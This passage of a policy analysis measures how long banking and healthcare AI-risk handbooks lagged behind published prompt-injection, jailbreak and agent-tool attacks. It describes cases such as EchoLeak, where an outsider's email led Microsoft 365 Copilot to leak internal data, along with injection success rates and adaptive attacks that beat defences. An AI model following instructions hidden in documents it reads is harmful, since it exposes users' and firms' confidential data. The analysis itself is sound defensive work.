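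The date for agents is the least certain. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory in September 2024, and counting from then would add seven months to every lag for agents. Greshake and colleagues had anticipated attacks on memory in 2023, so a well-informed committee could have foreseen the problem.

### When the Singapore handbook appeared

The publication date of the Singapore banks' handbook is the hardest to establish. The working group started in January 2024, and the cover is dated May 2025. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia gives 24 March 2026 as the publication date, but a copy was online by 7 March. A second file has 24 March in its name, so the firm was probably dating a later upload. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *AI & Data Management* page describes the handbook as "published" in one paragraph and "upcoming" in another.

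The handbook therefore became public between May 2025 and 7 March 2026. The lags below use the cover date, which makes them shorter. A bank outside the working group may have waited up to ten months longer to read the text.

### How long each handbook took to name the attacks

| Document | Direct injection (Sept 2022) | Indirect injection (Feb 2023) | Automated jailbreaks (July 2023) | Agents' tools and memory (April 2025) |
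|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC, February 2024 | 17 months | 12 months | 7 months | Partly, and before the 2025 attacks |
| Association of Banks in Singapore, May 2025 | 32 months | Not named | 22 months, as a testing method only | Not named |
| Joint Commission and CHAI, September 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| US financial framework, February 2026 | 41 months, by reference to NIST | 36 months, by reference to NIST | No known entry | No known entry |
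| MindForge, March 2026 | Not in its 17 considerations | Not in its 17 considerations | Not in its 17 considerations | Not in its 17 considerations |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council, June 2026 | 45 months | 40 months | 35 months, as jailbreaks in general | 14 months, as limits on agents' access |
| FINOS version 3, October 2026 | At most 49 months | At most 44 months | No separate entry | At most 18 months |

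The authors' field predicts these results better than the publication date does. FS-ISAC's paper is the oldest in the table and covers more than most of the later ones. The Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance 19 months later and named none of the attacks. In healthcare, the security body named both kinds of injection, while the governance bodies named neither. Seven documents are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is the same in both industries.

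The FINOS figures are upper limits because the maintainers revise the catalogue in place. The project became public in May 2025 and already covered systems that retrieve documents, so the catalogue probably listed both kinds of injection well before version 3.

FS-ISAC deserves credit for addressing automated jailbreaks with a lag of only seven months, but its paper treats them too lightly. Zou and colleagues found that attack text computed on open models also worked on some closed commercial ones, so a bank that rents a closed model is less protected from these attacks than FS-ISAC's paper suggests. FS-ISAC also warned in general terms about giving a model too many permissions, more than a year before Invariant Labs published its findings on agents.

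The 22-month figure for the Singapore handbook is generous, because Control 4.5 has banks generate hostile prompts automatically for their own tests, but the handbook doesn't warn that attackers can do the same. Control 3.6 adds to the exposure by proposing that banks connect extra agents and tools to a model to improve its answers. It has banks test the result for performance and undesirable responses, but doesn't mention that a hijacked model could misuse each new tool.

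Delays of this length have a precedent. A writer in the hacker magazine *Phrack* described SQL injection in December 1998, and the payment card industry's standard first required protection against it six years later, in December 2004. The AI handbooks have mostly been quicker, but the card standard was binding, and programmers could meet its requirement with a reliable fix.

### From naming to requiring

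Indirect injection matters most to firms that read outsiders' documents, so the next table follows that attack through the other three lags.

| Document | Control | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Suggested after 12 months | Not required | Voluntary, from February 2024 |
| Association of Banks in Singapore | None for documents | None for documents | Voluntary, public by 7 March 2026 |
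| Joint Commission and CHAI | None | None | Voluntary, from September 2025 |
| US financial framework | Optional examples | Optional examples of evidence | Voluntary, from February 2026 |
| MindForge | Guardrails in general | Testing in general | Voluntary, but MAS expects life-cycle controls by October 2028 |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council | Required after 40 months | Recommended after 40 months, for riskier systems | Voluntary, from June 2026 |
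| FINOS | Mitigations, after at most 44 months | None in the main entry | Voluntary, from October 2026 at the latest |

Only the Health Sector Coordinating Council uses the word "must" for a control against this attack. MAS is the only body in the table with power to enforce its expectations, and its timetable produces the longest lag, 68 months from February 2023 to October 2028. The delay does not hurt banks that already screen their documents, and it mostly helps those that were waiting for a deadline.

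### How strong the attacks are now

These lags matter more because the attacks still work, although jailbreaks have become harder. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that new filters had cut the jailbreak success rate in its automated tests from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had found a widely effective jailbreak for every system they tested, but that jailbreaking one model took them about 40 times as long as jailbreaking another released six months earlier.

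This progress is of limited use to a bank, because developers put their strongest filters around requests such as help with biological weapons.

Prompt injection remains a more serious problem for deployers. In 2025 the company Gray Swan and its partners reported on a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents. Only about 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded (more than 60,000), but most agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

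Anthropic published the same kind of figures in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The last column below shows what would have happened if every attempt had been independent.

| Attempts | Reported success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The gap in the last row suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time but failed against others fairly quickly, a difference that an average hides. A bank needs to know which group its task falls into, and it can only find out by testing its own system.

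How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. In tests reported in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks never succeeded in a coding test, but when the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 57 per cent of cases, even with extra safeguards. Developers have since released newer models, so these percentages may be too high for the best systems today.

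Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. For most of the 12, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A handbook that had required one of these defences by name would have been out of date within months.

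Defences that restrict what an agent can do have held up better, but they make the agent somewhat less capable. A Google-led team reported in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that its system completed 77 per cent of a set of tasks with guaranteed protection against certain attacks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. Many banks would accept that lower completion rate for payments. The guarantee covers the agent's actions and the flow of data, so it wouldn't stop a false statement in a loan file from producing a false summary.

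OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also sees no full fix for current models. He warned the same month that firms could face a wave of data breaches like the one SQL injection once caused if they add LLMs to their systems without designing for this weakness.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to leak internal information when the employee later asked it an ordinary question. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and the attack got past a filter Microsoft had built to catch hidden instructions.

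Aim Security had reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the attack worked on a widely used product, but not that criminals had used it.

The disclosure of EchoLeak came 28 months after the first public description of indirect injection and 16 months after FS-ISAC's paper. The Singapore handbook's cover is dated May 2025, one month before the disclosure, so the Association of Banks in Singapore couldn't have taken account of EchoLeak by then. It had nine months to do so before it put the handbook online in March 2026, but that copy still suggested that an office assistant which summarises emails may present very little risk.

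Only Microsoft could repair Copilot, but a better handbook could have prompted a bank to limit which files the assistant could read, or to keep it from reading outside email. Both measures make the assistant less useful, and a bank would be more willing to accept that if its own industry had warned of the danger.

### Do slow committees explain the lag?

The Singapore working group took about 16 months to produce its handbook, going by the date on its cover. The group chose which risks to address from the list in the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, a white paper that Linklaters dates to May 2024. That list could have been 22 months old by the time the handbook was online in March 2026.

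Slow drafting is a good explanation for the gap on agents, because Invariant Labs published its findings only a month before the cover date. It doesn't explain the gap on indirect injection, because Greshake and colleagues had described that attack 11 months before the group began work, and FS-ISAC published its paper the month after work began. Meeting twice as often wouldn't have helped the committee catch the attack if none of its members was looking for it.

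MindForge's handbook may become outdated in the same way. RegTech Analyst's *MAS releases AI risk management toolkit for finance* (2026) reports that updates will come "periodically", to reflect new technology and the regulator's expectations. A fixed trigger would be more useful, such as a commitment by the workgroup to review the text within 60 days of any new entry on OWASP's list.

### The cost of divided responsibility

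Divided responsibility fits the table better. The Singapore group left cybersecurity to other committees, and its text misses indirect injection. Information about prompt injection was available in Singapore. In *Beware of rogue chatbots that introduce security risks*, Chia (2024) reported that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had published guidelines on 15 October 2024 urging businesses to test AI systems frequently. According to the report, such tests could catch prompt injection and were especially important for public chatbots and those connected to confidential customer data.

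That was seven months before the date on the banks' handbook. A bank that read both texts would have been better prepared than one that read only its own association's advice. Large banks have security teams who follow the agency's work, as defenders of the division can fairly say, but the people who choose guardrails for a summariser may never speak to those teams, and the handbook gives them no reason to.

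The missing pass marks are a separate problem. They cause no delay, but they let the test lag formally end while the system stays as weak as before. Updating requirements faster doesn't fix this. FINOS, for example, keeps the most current catalogue in the table, but its main entry on prompt injection has no pass mark either.

### Is a lag in the text a lag in protection?

The best defence of the handbooks is that general controls stay useful longer than lists of attacks. Tan reports that respondents to MAS's consultation on its guidelines expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. FS-ISAC's warning about specific countermeasures also supports this defence.

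The table supports this defence for controls on what a system can do. A hospital that gives an agent only the access it needs will limit the damage from a malicious tool, even if its handbook doesn't describe such tools. The defence is much weaker for controls on text. For example, a general principle does not extend the Singapore handbook's input filter to uploaded loan files.

General wording also makes a lag impossible to measure. MindForge's 17 considerations name none of the attacks, so no new attack can make them out of date. Each firm must work out for itself what the attacks are, and small firms are the least able to do that.

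A second defence is that handbooks can stay current by pointing to a list that someone else maintains. OWASP's first list for LLMs, published in August 2023, covered direct injection 11 months after it became known and indirect injection six months after. Its February 2025 guide to threats against agents included tool misuse and memory poisoning before Invariant Labs had published its findings. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* refers readers to OWASP and to ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI from the US non-profit MITRE.

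References of this kind would have removed most of the naming lags in the table if they had pointed to the latest edition. The US financial framework refers to a NIST profile from July 2024, which couldn't have covered the tool attacks of 2025. References help less with the other lags, because OWASP can tell a bank that injection is a risk but not how many failures are acceptable in a lending tool.

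The third defence is that nobody can require a complete solution that doesn't exist. That is true, and a handbook shouldn't require a bank to block every injection. But this doesn't explain why most of the texts fail to require partial measures, four of which the Health Sector Coordinating Council required in June 2026. The defence explains the absence of tests even less, because a firm can test a system it can't fully protect. In December 2023, 17 months before the date on the Singapore handbook, Microsoft researchers published BIPIA, the set of test attacks that IMDA now recommends for indirect injection.

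Divided responsibility accounts for more than any other explanation on either side. It fits the contrast between security and governance authors in both banking and healthcare, and it explains why one group could name an attack in early 2024 that another left out a year later.

### The MAS and ABS taskforce

Singapore's regulator and banks have since created a group that could close part of this gap. On 28 July 2026 they announced the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce, whose members had been working together since May. According to the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Association of Banks in Singapore's *MAS and ABS Establish Taskforce to Strengthen Cyber and Technology Resilience* (2026), it brings together leaders in cybersecurity, technology resilience and AI. The handbook's working group, by contrast, drew its members from data management.

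| Area of work | What the taskforce plans | How it could help with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Industry collaboration | Firms share experience and work with outside experts | A bank that finds hidden instructions in a loan file could warn the others |
| Capability uplift | Firms try out AI-based defensive tools | Banks could compare injection detectors on the same set of documents |
| Guidance development | The taskforce writes guidance on new measures and controls | It could extend the handbook's input filter to uploaded files |

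The last column describes possibilities, because the announcement doesn't mention prompt injection. The taskforce is mainly concerned about criminals who use powerful models to find weaknesses in banks' systems and attack them at scale. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which a bank's own model follows instructions hidden in an outsider's document, although the same criminals could use AI to write better hidden instructions.

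Membership is narrow. Besides MAS and the association, it includes the three large local banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB), the Singapore Exchange, the payments network NETS and Banking Computer Services, which runs shared systems for banks. It doesn't include the foreign banks that helped write the handbook, such as Citi and HSBC, or any insurers. A small group may work faster, but insurers read at least as many outside documents as banks do. The announcement gave no date for the guidance.

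CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reported in October that Singapore's IMDA had also launched the first version of a starter kit for testing whether agents are safe and reliable. That was 18 months after Invariant Labs published its findings. The kit is for organisations in general, so banks will still need tests for payments and lending.

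MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, told the Singapore Fintech Festival on 19 November that existing safeguards were insufficient to ensure that consumers' agents act safely and follow their users' instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026). He spoke 19 months after the first public attack on agents' tools. MAS plans to consult on further guidance for agents in 2027, so any new expectations will come at least two years after many of the attacks they need to address.
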